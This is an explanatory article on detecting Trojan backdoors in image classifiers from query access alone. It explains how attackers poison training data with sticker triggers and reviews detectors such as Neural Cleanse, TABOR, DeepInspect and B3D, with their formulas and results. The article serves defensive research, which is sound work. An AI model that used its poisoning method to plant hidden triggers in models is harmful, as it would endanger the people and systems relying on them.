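# Black-box Trojan detection: reconstructing triggers from a model's outputs

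## What is a Trojan in a neural network, and what can a tester learn from queries alone?

A Trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Most research on Trojans concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label, or class, from a fixed list. The network computes its answer using a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts on example images until most answers are correct. No programmer writes the rules, so a reviewer can't find the Trojan in the code and delete it. In black-box Trojan detection, a tester looks for the Trojan by feeding inputs to the model and reading its outputs, and if possible reconstructs a trigger that activates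 it.

A classifier that sorts photographs of traffic signs into 43 classes may label a speed-limit sign and a road-works sign correctly, but label either one "Stop" when it has a small coloured sticker on it. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a similar case. Earlier, in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to classify stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, an error that could send a self-driving car straight through a junction.

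An attacker needs some control over a model's training, and developers can give it to them through ordinary ways of saving effort. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) describes three: using images that someone else collected or labelled, renting someone else's computers for training, and downloading a finished model.

### How the behaviour gets in

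To build the sign classifier's Trojan, the attacker first picks a sticker and a target class, here "Stop". Next comes the poisoning. The attacker takes a share of the training images, pastes the sticker onto each, changes their labels to "Stop" and puts them back among the rest. Training then runs as usual. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write what it minimises as two sums of the same error measure L:

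Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(x̃), ỹ) over the poisoned images

Here f is the network, x an image with its true label y, and x̃ a poisoned image with the attacker's label ỹ. The training procedure treats both sums alike. A network whose weights make both sums small classifies a sign by its appearance when there is no sticker, and by the sticker when there is one. In experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the attack worked when only 10% of the training images were poisoned. In their traffic-sign networks, they also found three groups of neurons, in the last layer that extracts visual features, that became active only when the trigger was in the image. A tester who can only send queries cannot observe those neurons.

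A standard formula describes the sticker itself:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

x is the original image, and x′ is the image with the trigger. The mask m has one entry per pixel, 1 where the sticker covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and the pattern p holds the sticker's colours. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so x′ has the original pixel wherever m is 0 and the sticker's pixel wherever m is 1. In a 32 × 32 image, a 3 × 3 sticker sets nine of the 1,024 mask entries to 1, less than one percent of the image. The sum of the mask's entries, |m|, measures the size of the trigger.

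The formula covers little besides patches. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) shows a traffic sign with four other kinds of trigger: a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, a colour filter, a slight warping, and a disturbance that the attacker's software has learned to generate.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

A buyer normally tests a classifier on images that the supplier has not seen, and accepts it if enough answers are right. None of those images has the sticker, so the test never activates the Trojan. Dong and colleagues trained 43 normal classifiers on German traffic signs and 129 Trojaned ones, with triggers of one, four or nine pixels. On clean images, the normal models averaged 98.84% accuracy and the Trojaned models averaged between 98.74% and 98.79%, a difference of about six to thirteen images in a test set of 12,630.

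The gap in accuracy was less consistent when Gu and colleagues tried a harder task, finding and classifying American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. Their clean network scored 90.0%. The network with a yellow square as its trigger scored 89.3%, the one with a picture of a bomb 87.1%, and the one with a flower 90.2%. All three misclassified more than 90% of the stop signs that carried the trigger. A buyer who also had the clean network might question the bomb model's 2.9-point drop, but buyers don't usually have it, and a low score has many innocent causes. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

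### Measuring the trigger's effect

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs that receive the attacker's output once the trigger is on them. In the notation of Popovic and colleagues:

ASR = |{(x, y) ∈ D : f(x′) = φ(y)}| / |D|

D is a set of test images with their true labels, and φ is the attacker's rule for turning a true label into a false one. If the model classifies 990 of 1,000 stickered signs as "Stop", the ASR is 99%. Popovic and colleagues keep images of the target class in D, while Guo and colleagues remove them in their overview. The choice matters little when the ASR is near 100%, but more when it is low. With ten equally common classes, a sticker that has no effect scores about 10% if those images are kept and close to zero if they are removed.

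The rule φ comes in three common forms.

| Labelling scheme | Rule | In the traffic-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All2One | φ(y) = t for every class y | Any sign with the sticker becomes "Stop" |
| One2One | class s becomes t; the attack concerns no other class | Only "Speed limit (50)" with the sticker becomes "Stop" |
| All2All | φ(y) = (y + 1) mod the number of classes | Each sign with the sticker becomes the next class on the list |

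All three are easy to plant. On handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another, and in the worst case the trigger failed on 0.09% of images. In their All2All network, which misread each digit as the next when the trigger was present, it failed on 0.56%.

Some of these schemes are much harder for a tester to detect than others. Suppose the tester pastes a candidate sticker on signs of all 43 classes, in equal numbers, and counts how many the model labels "Stop". With the planted All2One sticker, nearly all of them are. A perfect One2One sticker changes the label for only one class in 43, about 2% of the images, so it looks like a failure unless the tester counts the source class separately. The All2All sticker spreads its effect over every label, so no single class stands out.

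### What the tester can see, and what else the tester holds

A tester with white-box access has the network's weights and can compute its activations, the values inside the network, and its gradients, which give the direction and rate at which each output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Query access provides much less. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as the ability to submit inputs and receive predictions, either labels or confidences. Query access therefore has two grades, depending on which kind of prediction the tester receives.

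With score access, the model returns a probability for every class, while label-only access gives just the most probable class. Suppose the tester puts a candidate sticker on a speed-limit sign and the probability of "Stop" rises from 0.02 to 0.07. The scores show that the sticker moves the output toward "Stop", so the tester can build on it, but a tester who sees only labels gets "Speed limit (50)" both times and learns almost nothing. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021), which presents a label-only detector, explains that estimating a gradient from labels works well only for images that already lie near the boundary between two classes, and that it is hard to get them there.

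Access to the model is one matter and the tester's other materials are another. Detectors differ in both:

- Dong and colleagues assume scores, plus either clean images (all 12,630 test pictures in the traffic-sign experiment) or synthetic ones that they generate by querying the model.
- Guo and colleagues assume labels in *AEVA*, plus 40 clean images per class.
- Popovic and colleagues assume a small set of clean images and a single copy of the model, which they can run but not differentiate. They also assume that the tester knows some general families of trigger, though not the details of any attack.

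Having only a single copy of the model makes detection harder, because some detectors learn from a library of clean and Trojaned reference models, which few buyers have or could afford to train. Without reference models, the tester has to get a standard of comparison from the suspect model itself, for instance by comparing one class with the others.

Papers use "black-box" for different levels of access. Dong and colleagues point out that DeepInspect, a 2019 detector whose paper has "black-box" in its title, needs no clean data but does need the model's gradients. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses the term more strictly, for a defender who can only query the model, and counts having validation data as gray-box access. Under that definition, a tester who also has clean photographs of signs has gray-box access.

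### Who has only queries?

The clearest case of query-only access is a purchased service. Dong and colleagues note that hospitals, banks and governments buy face recognition, medical image analysis or risk assessment from vendors who keep the model on their own servers and answer queries through a programming interface (API). Even with skilled staff, the buyer cannot inspect the model's internals. Guo and colleagues add the case of models inside embedded devices, and argue that these, like many cloud services, often do not return probabilities either.

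The second case is an outside inspector. Dong and colleagues expect that organisations without the expertise to test a model will ask a third party to do it, and that privacy concerns will limit the third party to queries. But the inspector's access depends on the contract. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a method for models that link images and text, also has a third-party security firm inspect the model, but the firm gets the full weights.

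Anyone who downloads a language model has its weights, so query-only methods are not the only possible way to test it for Trojans. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) nevertheless considers a user who has downloaded a model from a public repository and can only type inputs and read outputs. Such a user typically lacks the training data and a clean original for comparison, and may also lack the skill to work with the weights, so query-only methods may still be the convenient choice.

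### The shortcut

A tester can check one candidate sticker by pasting it on fifty different signs, querying the model with each and counting the answers. Trying every sticker is infeasible, because a 3 × 3 patch with 256 brightness levels in each of three colour channels has about 10^65 possible colourings, and a 32 × 32 picture has 900 places to put it. The tester needs a way to tell which direction to search in, and some reason to believe that there is a trigger to find.

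Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a detector from 2019 that uses the weights, supplied the reason. They picture a classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one per class. Normally it takes a large change to carry images of every other class into the region for "Stop". A Trojan opens a shortcut, because nine pixels now carry any sign there from anywhere. Write δ(c) for the smallest change that sends all images to class c, t for the target class and |T| for the size of the planted trigger. Then

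δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(c) for every other class c

The left half follows almost from logic alone. The planted trigger is itself a change that sends all images to t, so the smallest such change cannot be larger. The tester therefore does not have to recover the attacker's exact sticker, since any working trigger reveals the Trojan. The right half assumes that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, and that no other class can be reached by an equally small change. This can fail because some clean models contain natural triggers, small patterns that have the same effect without any attacker. The left half can also fail when the Trojan is One2One, because its trigger does not send all images to t.

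A successful search is stronger evidence than a failed one because it produces a sticker that anyone can test on fresh photographs. A failed search may mean that the model is clean, or that the tester searched only for patches while the attacker used a colour filter.

Small changes to an input can fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with, so finding one is not in itself evidence of tampering. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model, usually an honestly trained one, gets it wrong. The alteration is normally made for one image and, according to Wang and colleagues in *Neural Cleanse*, has no effect on others, whereas a trigger works on many images. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, also observes that an attacker facing an honestly trained sign classifier has to search for a sticker pattern that happens to fool it, while one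 who controls the training can choose any sticker and train the network to respond to it. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single small changes that mislead an honestly trained model on most images, and black and white stickers on real road signs that fooled an untampered classifier. A tester therefore looks for a change that is small, works across many images and sends them all to the same class.

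### Scoring a detector

Researchers measure attack success rate (ASR) over inputs, but they measure a detector's performance over models. They train a collection of clean and Trojaned models, run the detector on each and compare its results with the truth. The true-positive rate is the share of Trojaned models that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the score-based detector of Dong and colleagues flagged 147 of 150 Trojaned models (98%) and 2 of 50 clean ones (4%). Two false alarms among only 50 clean models are compatible with a long-run false-positive rate anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

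Most detectors compute a score for each model and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more Trojans but raises more false alarms. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random Trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two Trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the Trojaned model scores higher in three of the four pairings and the AUROC is 0.75. The meaning of an AUROC also depends on what the detector is classifying. Dong and colleagues report 0.9946 on traffic signs for telling stickered images from clean ones after reconstructing a trigger, which is easier than telling Trojaned models from clean ones.

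The chance that a flagged model has a Trojan also depends on how common Trojans are. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 had one, and a tester ran a detector with the 98% and 4% rates above on all 1,000. It would flag about 10 Trojaned models and about 40 clean ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

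## How are triggers reconstructed when the model's weights are available?

A tester who has the weights can use the model's gradients to reconstruct a trigger step by step. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang and colleagues do this for every class, then check whether one class needed a much smaller trigger than the others. Later detectors that rely only on queries keep the *Neural Cleanse* objective but minimise it differently.

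### The inversion objective

For each class c, Neural Cleanse searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

[average over x in X of ℓ(c, f((1 − m)·x + m·p))] + λ·|m|

X is a set of clean images, and the expression inside f pastes a sticker on one of them. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives class c. It is zero when the model is certain of c, 0.69 when the probability is 50% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The first term therefore falls as the sticker sends more images to c, and the second falls as the sticker shrinks. The number λ sets how heavily the sticker's size counts relative to the classification loss. Without the size term, the search could cover the whole picture with a stop sign, which would work on any good classifier and so would not be evidence of a Trojan.

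An attacker's mask normally contains only zeros and ones, but a search restricted to such masks has no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues therefore let every mask entry take any value between 0 and 1. An entry of 0.3 blends 30% of the sticker's colour with 70% of the original pixel. A small change to an entry now changes the model's output only slightly, so the objective has a derivative. The attacker's own mask is still a possible answer. However, |m| no longer counts covered pixels, because twelve fully covered pixels and twenty-four half-covered ones both have size 12.

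### Following the gradient

Write g for the derivative of the loss with respect to one colour value of the stickered image. The chain rule then gives the derivatives that the search needs:

- for a pattern value: m·g
- for a mask entry: Σ g·(p − x) + λ, where the sum runs over the pixel's three colour channels

The search averages these gradients over the images and moves each value a little in the direction that lowers the objective. A pixel's colour has more effect when the mask exposes more of it. A mask entry grows only if adding more of the sticker's colour reduces the loss faster than it raises the λ-weighted penalty; otherwise it shrinks. Averaging largely cancels changes that help on one sign but hurt on another.

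A 32 × 32 colour picture has 1,024 mask entries and 3,072 pattern values, and the search uses a derivative for each of these 4,096 numbers. Backpropagation, the standard way of working backwards through a network's layers, provides the information to compute them all in one pass per image, but it requires the weights.

In *visualizer.py*, the program file that runs the search, Wang (2018) stores an unrestricted number u for each mask entry and sets the entry to roughly (tanh u + 1)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1. The code does the same for the pattern. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes to recent gradients, then updates the mask and pattern together.

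### Adjusting λ

No single λ works for every class. A value that is too small leaves the sticker larger than it needs to be, and one that is too large shrinks it until it stops working. Wang's code starts with λ at zero, so that the search first finds a sticker of any size that works. Once at least 99% of the images have gone to class c for ten steps in a row, the code sets λ to a preset starting value. After that, by default, it multiplies λ by 1.5 after another ten steps in a row at 99% or above, and divides it by about 1.8 after ten in a row below 99%. The sticker shrinks until it begins to fail, starts working again as λ falls, and then shrinks again. The code keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%. It stops early once it has both raised and lowered λ and twenty steps have passed without a real reduction in mask size. If no mask ever reaches 99%, it returns the last one it tried.

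Because the search targets a 99% success rate on every class, it tends to reach that rate whether or not the model has a Trojan. In *CLIP-Inspector*, reconstructed triggers had average success rates between 99.3% and 99.7% on clean models and on models Trojaned by four different attacks. A high success rate is therefore not evidence of a Trojan, so the detector has to rely on the size of the mask.

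### The outlier test

After the search, the tester has one mask size per class, s₁ to s_N. Neural Cleanse compares them in three lines:

M = median of all the sizes

MAD = median of |s_c − M| over all classes

anomaly index of class c = |s_c − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so multiplying the median absolute deviation (MAD) by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, because an unusually large mask is not suspicious.

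Suppose five classes need masks of size 12, 80, 90, 100 and 115. The median is 90, the deviations are 78, 10, 0, 10 and 25, and their median is 10. The class with the mask of 12 has an index of 78 / 14.8, or about 5.3, and the class with the mask of 80 has an index of 0.7. A calculation using the mean and standard deviation would miss the Trojan, because the small mask lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation so much that the mask's size is less than two standard deviations from the mean.

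### What the original experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested six Trojaned image classifiers. They made four by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training images with a white square in the bottom right corner. The other two came from researchers who had invented a different attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons.

| Classifier | Classes | Planted trigger | Planted size | Recovered size |
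|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 4 × 4 square | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 4 × 4 square | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 1,283 | 5 × 5 square | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 24 × 24 square | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, "Trojan Square" | 2,622 | Square, 7% of the image | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, "Trojan Watermark" | 2,622 | Text and symbol, 7% of the image | 3,598 | 574.2 |

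All six Trojaned models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. The test also identified the right target class each time, although it wrongly flagged 23 other people in the YouTube model and one in Trojan Square. The researchers think these classes really are easier to reach than the rest, and consider the flags a useful warning. Chance could also produce many of them, since about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, which for 1,283 classes would be about 29.

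The recovered stickers all worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they were not always copies of the attacker's. For the four white squares, the search found the right corner and a roughly similar shape, with some pixels missing and others in different colours. In the last two models, it found triggers in a different part of the picture, about one eleventh and one sixth the size of the planted ones. The recovered stickers can differ because the size penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the Trojan, and because the model may never have learned the exact sticker, but this hardly matters for detection.

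Larger triggers are harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on traffic signs, they could no longer distinguish the target class from the others once the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. In the model that recognizes 1,283 faces, they could still detect triggers covering 39% of the picture, because ordinary classes in that model also need larger masks.

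The search is also slow when there are many classes. Searching the YouTube model took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours in total. The researchers cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping the first search early and running the full one only on the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones.

Six Trojaned models are a small sample, and other researchers have had less success. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) generated a large set of Trojaned digit classifiers with varied triggers and training settings. Neural Cleanse flagged only about 18% of them. Later versions of the approach did better. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme that tested detectors in successive rounds, states that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds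 but often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning.

### What TABOR adds

*TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines what a search like Neural Cleanse's returns when it does not find the planted trigger. On traffic signs, the false triggers were often very large or scattered across the picture, and some covered the sign itself. Even correct reconstructions could extend past the edges of the planted sticker. *TABOR* adds a penalty to the objective for each of these four faults. For example, to penalise a sticker that hides the sign, it blanks out the masked area and checks whether the model can still recognise the rest. This relies on the paper's assumption that attackers put triggers in the corners, so a real trigger in the middle of the sign would also be penalised.

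Guo, Wang and colleagues simplified this in the 2020 published version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They kept the size penalty and added a separate step that trims each recovered trigger to the pixels that matter most for the result. In the outlier test, they replaced mask size with a score that combines the trigger's success rate with the amount trimmed, since false triggers tend to lose more.

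They then trained 20 Trojaned models on each of five datasets. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 54 of the 100 models and TABOR in all 100, though both sometimes flagged other classes too. When the researchers applied TABOR's score to the triggers that Neural Cleanse had found, the total rose to 82, so more than half of the improvement came from a better comparison between classes. Neural Cleanse flagged two of the five clean models, and TABOR flagged none.

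The advantage looks smaller in independent tests. Dong and colleagues ran both detectors on hundreds of models and found that their accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point on all three datasets. Both scored 100% on traffic signs, whereas Guo, Wang and colleagues reported that Neural Cleanse found the target class in only 5 of 20 Trojaned models. Trigger size may explain part of the difference, because Dong and colleagues planted triggers of at most nine pixels, while the traffic-sign triggers in the 2019 version of TABOR measured from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 pixels. But Wang and colleagues had detected white squares of those sizes with Neural Cleanse, so differences in the models or in the detector's settings probably matter too.

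### DeepInspect and the dispute over its access

Both detectors need clean images, which a buyer may not have. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) is designed to work without them. It assumes that the tester knows the input image size and the number of classes, and receives the model's confidence scores.

DeepInspect first makes substitute data through model inversion. For each class t, it adjusts an image x by gradient descent to minimise 1 − f_t(x), where f_t(x) is the model's probability for t. The model must classify the resulting image as a traffic sign, but the image need not look like a real one.

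It then trains a generator, a second neural network that takes a class t and some random noise z and produces a trigger G(z, t). The trigger has no separate mask. DeepInspect simply adds it to a substitute image, giving x′ = x + G(z, t). The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns by trying to fool another network, the discriminator, that is learning at the same time. Here the suspect model takes the discriminator's place and its weights stay fixed. The generator's loss has three parts:

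- minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to t on the triggered image
- a term meant to keep the model from distinguishing triggered images from the originals
- max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − threshold), which penalises the trigger's total magnitude only above a limit that the tester sets

Chen and colleagues weight these so that the triggers succeed at least 95% of the time. The outlier test uses the same constant and cut-off as Neural Cleanse, but calculates the MAD only from classes below the median.

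On five Trojaned models, the target class had an index between 3.15 and 6.91, while the clean counterparts stayed below 2. DeepInspect uses one generator for all classes, so it ran 5.3 times as fast as Neural Cleanse with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast with 2,622, though it was slower with 10 or 43. It also detected traffic-sign triggers of three sizes that Neural Cleanse missed, but Neural Cleanse had to use the substitute images in that comparison. Chen and colleagues found the two detectors about equally good with real clean images.

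*DeepInspect* describes its method as the first black-box Trojan detector and says it needs only API access. Dong and colleagues object that it needs gradients. Guo and colleagues agree in *AEVA*, pointing out that training the generator requires the model's parameters.

The method as Chen and colleagues describe it bears this out. To improve the generator, the tester has to know how a change in its weights w would affect the loss L. For the part of the loss that depends on the model's output, the chain rule gives

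∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂f · ∂f/∂x′ · ∂G/∂w

The tester can calculate the first factor from the model's output and the last from their own generator. The middle factor is the suspect model's response to small changes in each pixel, which an API that returns probabilities does not supply. Model inversion needs the same derivatives, because it also uses gradient descent on pixels. Chen and colleagues defend the black-box label by saying that trigger recovery needs no information about the model's internals. DeepInspect never examines a particular neuron or layer, but backpropagation through the model uses all of its weights.

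The 2019 version of TABOR has the same inconsistency. Guo, Wang and colleagues assume that the user sees only output probabilities, but they minimise their objective with Adam, which needs gradients.

A tester could in principle estimate the missing factor from queries, but neither paper describes how. The simplest method changes one colour value at a time and queries the model after each change. For a single 32 × 32 colour picture, one gradient takes more than 3,000 queries, and the search needs a new gradient at every step.

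## How can a trigger be reconstructed from output probabilities alone?

A tester who receives probabilities can calculate the Neural Cleanse objective F(m, p) for any mask m and pattern p, but not its gradient. Dong and colleagues' detector, B3D (black-box backdoor detection), therefore uses a gradient-free search, which needs only values of F. At each step, B3D tries 50 random masks and 50 random patterns and uses the resulting values to work out which pixels and colours lower F.

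### A distribution over stickers

Where Neural Cleanse lets a mask cover a pixel partly, B3D gives each pixel a probability of being on. To draw a mask, it tosses a separate biased coin for every pixel, which statisticians call a Bernoulli variable. The probabilities can change by small amounts, even though every mask that B3D draws from them still consists of zeros and ones. For the pattern, B3D draws each colour value from a Gaussian, or normal, distribution around a central value:

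m ~ Bernoulli(g(θm))

p = g(θp + σε), with ε ~ N(0, 1)

g(θ) = (tanh θ + 1)/2

The search adjusts θm, which has one number per mask pixel, and θp, which has one per colour value. These numbers can take any value, and g converts them to the range from 0 to 1, much as Neural Cleanse does. The constant σ, which Dong and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how much the colours vary between draws. Instead of minimising F for one sticker, B3D minimises its average over all the stickers it might draw:

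J(θm, θp) = E[F(m, p)]

J falls when the distribution shifts toward stickers with a low loss. It changes smoothly with θm, so it has a gradient to follow.

### Estimating the gradient from losses

Take a single mask pixel and hold everything else fixed. Let F(1) be the loss when the pixel is on, F(0) the loss when it is off, and g the probability that it is on. Then

J = g·F(1) + (1 − g)·F(0)

The derivative of g with respect to θ is 2g(1 − g), so

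dJ/dθ = 2g(1 − g)·(F(1) − F(0))

A tester could compute this by trying the pixel both ways, but would have to repeat the comparison for each of the 1,024 pixels in a small picture. Random draws give the same result on average if the tester multiplies each loss by 2(m − g). A draw with the pixel on has probability g and contributes F(1)·2(1 − g). A draw with it off has probability 1 − g and contributes −F(0)·2g. The expected contribution is

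g·F(1)·2(1 − g) − (1 − g)·F(0)·2g = 2g(1 − g)·(F(1) − F(0))

which is the derivative again. With k draws, the estimate for the whole mask is therefore

∂J/∂θm ≈ (1/k) Σ F(m_j)·2(m_j − g(θm))

This is a case of a general rule that Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, call the log-likelihood trick. For a distribution π(z) with adjustable parameters,

∇E[F(z)] = E[F(z)·∇log π(z)]

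For a Bernoulli pixel, ∇log π is 2(m − g). The rule differentiates only the distribution, which the tester chose and knows completely, so it never needs the gradient of F.

Suppose a pixel has g = 0.5, the loss is 1 when it is on and 3 when it is off, and B3D draws it once on and once off. The "on" draw contributes 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the "off" draw contributes 3 × 2 × (−0.5) = −3, so the estimated derivative is their average, −1. A negative derivative means that raising θ lowers the expected loss. With Dong and colleagues' learning rate of 0.05, the first update raises θ from 0 to 0.05, and the probability that the pixel is on rises from 50% to about 52.5%.

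The two draws can also match. If both come up "on", the estimate is +1 and the update goes the wrong way; if both come up "off", the estimate is −3. Each of these outcomes has a one-in-four chance, and the average over all cases is exactly −1. The estimate is thus correct on average but noisy, and more draws make it steadier. Too few draws make the search unstable, and too many waste queries. Dong and colleagues chose k = 50 and report similar results for anything from 20 to 100.

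B3D draws all the pixels of a mask at once, so it can use the same 50 losses for every pixel. This makes the method practical but adds noise, because B3D can credit a pixel with a low loss that another pixel caused. These errors tend to cancel over many draws, since B3D draws each pixel independently.

For the pattern, B3D shifts every colour value by a random amount and weights each shift by the loss that follows:

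∂J/∂θp ≈ (1/(kσ)) Σ F(g(θm), g(θp + σε_j))·ε_j

If a draw of ε = +1 for some colour value gives a loss of 2.0 and a draw of −1 gives 2.2, the estimate is (2.0 − 2.2)/(2 × 0.1) = −1, and the update raises that value.

B3D simplifies both estimates. When it samples masks, it keeps the pattern at its central value instead of averaging over random patterns. When it samples patterns, it uses the probabilities g(θm) as the mask, so a pixel with a probability of 0.3 takes 30% of its colour from the sticker. Some of the stickers it submits to the model are therefore partly transparent, even though its sampled masks are not.

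### The algorithm step by step

For each class c, B3D chooses starting values for θm and θp and then repeats these steps until the search converges:

1. Pick a random batch of clean images.
2. Draw 50 masks, paste the current pattern onto the batch through each one, and query the model to get 50 losses.
3. Estimate the gradient for θm from those losses.
4. Draw 50 patterns, get their losses in the same way, and estimate the gradient for θp.
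5. Update θm and θp with Adam, and adjust λ by the success rate of recent steps, as Neural Cleanse does.

Each round therefore takes 100 queries per image in the batch, against more than 3,000 for changing one colour value at a time.

Once every class has a mask, B3D looks for an unusually small one. Dong and colleagues found that the test based on the median absolute deviation sometimes performed poorly, especially with few classes, because it assumes that mask sizes follow a normal distribution. They therefore also flag any mask smaller than a quarter of the median. If the median size were 40, a mask of 9 would be flagged however widely the other sizes varied. They gave Neural Cleanse the same extra rule, so their experiments compare the two detectors' search methods, not their outlier tests.

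### Why B3D uses plain gradients

B3D takes its search distribution from natural evolution strategies, but doesn't use the natural gradient they are named after. "Natural Evolution Strategies" (Wierstra et al.) uses natural gradients because its method also learns how widely to search. As the search closes in on an answer, the spread σ has to shrink, but the typical size of a plain gradient step grows in proportion to 1/σ, so the search overshoots and has to start again. A natural gradient avoids this by measuring a step by how much it changes the distribution, rather than how much it changes the parameters. In practice, this means dividing the plain gradient by the Fisher information.

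In B3D, dividing by the Fisher information would only rescale the pattern's gradient by a constant, because the spread of the colours is fixed. For a mask pixel, however, the Fisher information is 4g(1 − g), which is 1 when g = 0.5 but only about 0.04 when g = 0.99. Dividing by it would multiply the gradient of a nearly settled pixel by about 25. Such a pixel still comes up "off" about once in a hundred draws, and that draw would contribute about −50 times the loss instead of −2 times. Dong and colleagues expect most pixels to approach 0 or 1 as the search converges, so natural gradients would make the search unstable near its end.

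The formula for a single pixel shows why the probabilities move to the extremes. J = g·F(1) + (1 − g)·F(0) is a straight line in g, so its lowest point is at g = 0 or g = 1 unless the two losses are equal. The same is true of each pixel in a full mask while the others stay fixed, so an intermediate value of g never gives a lower J than both 0 and 1. This isn't true of Neural Cleanse, because a faint sticker spread over many pixels can have a smaller total |m| than a solid one.

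The recovered masks differ as this predicts. On small photographs, Neural Cleanse's masks were often faint, while B3D's were closer to solid. For planted triggers of nine pixels, the average recovered size was 2.3 with Neural Cleanse and 3.5 with B3D. Dong and colleagues think Neural Cleanse's smaller masks come from its use of true gradients. They also attribute most of its false alarms to faint masks, which can make an untouched class look easy to reach.

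### When the tester has no images

B3D needs clean images to paste stickers on. Its variant B3D-SS, where SS stands for synthetic samples, makes its own. For each class c, it starts from random images and changes each one until the model assigns it to c, again using only queries:

x ← x − η·(1/(kσ)) Σ ℓ(c, f(x + δ_j))·δ_j

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, η is the step size and each δ_j is a random disturbance of the whole image. The formula has the same form as the pattern update. B3D-SS disturbs the image, measures the loss and moves the image away from disturbances that give a high loss.

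The synthetic images have to cover all classes evenly. If a tester used unmodified random noise and the model labelled 99% of it "Stop", a blank mask would reach the 99% success rate that the search aims for. "Stop" would then look like the target class whether or not the model had a Trojan. B3D-SS avoids this by making 100 images for each class, or 4,300 for the 43 traffic signs. The planted trigger must also work on the synthetic images, and few other small stickers should work on them. Otherwise, the search may settle on a sticker unrelated to the Trojan.

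Starting from random noise worked well enough for 32 × 32 pixel images, but not for 224 × 224 pixel images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the larger images having 49 times as many values. For ImageNet they used images from BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic photographs. This weakens the claim that B3D-SS works without data, because someone testing a model on large medical scans, for example, would need a generator trained on similar scans.

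### Accuracy compared with white-box detectors

Dong and colleagues trained 572 classifiers using ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network. For CIFAR-10, they trained 50 clean models and 150 Trojaned ones, whose triggers were randomly coloured squares of one, four or nine pixels at random positions. The traffic-sign models included 129 Trojaned ones, with each of the 43 classes as the target once for each trigger size. For a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they trained 50 clean models and 150 Trojaned ones, using three different 15 × 15 pixel patterns as triggers. They later repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 200 models of an older design, VGG-16.

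The table gives the share of models, clean and Trojaned together, that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Access | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| TABOR | Weights | 95.5% | 100% | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| B3D | Scores | 97.5% | 100% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| B3D-SS | Scores, no clean images | 97.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 97.5% |

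In the first column, B3D led Neural Cleanse by five models out of 200. Neural Cleanse caught 148 Trojaned models to B3D's 147, and fell behind only because it flagged more clean ones. On VGG-16, Neural Cleanse led by three models. Chance could explain gaps of this size, so the results suggest that B3D is about as accurate as the white-box detectors. The figures for TABOR are less certain because Dong and colleagues adapted an unofficial version of its code, as no official one had been released.

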